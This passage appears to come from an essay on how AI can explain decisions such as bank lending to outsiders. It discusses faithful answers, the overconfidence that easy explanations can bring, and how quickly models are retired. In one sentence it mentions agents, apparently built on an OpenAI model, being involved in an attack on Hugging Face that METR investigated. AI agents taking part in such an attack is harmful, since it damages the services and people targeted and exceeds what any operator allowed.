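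AI's clearest advantage is in answering outsiders' questions. It can respond to a baker at midnight, try a different comparison when the first one fails, and give a judge a more detailed account of the same decision. This is close to what Hazlett means by explaining. Such answers would greatly help applicants who now get a form letter, provided they are faithful and the bank can't switch the service off when it becomes inconvenient.

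Easy answers can also make people overconfident. In experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online thought they were better able to explain unrelated things. An official who can query an AI at any time may think she understands the banking system and not realize she doesn't until the AI is wrong or unavailable. She could find out sooner by regularly trying to explain a recent change in lending without the AI's help.

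AI models also disappear faster than mathematicians do. By the time METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the agents. The mathematicians have spent more than thirty years publishing their new proof, with help from many of the original authors. If a bank replaces its model every year, people have twelve months to read and test the old model's account of its lending and learn to explain it to someone else.
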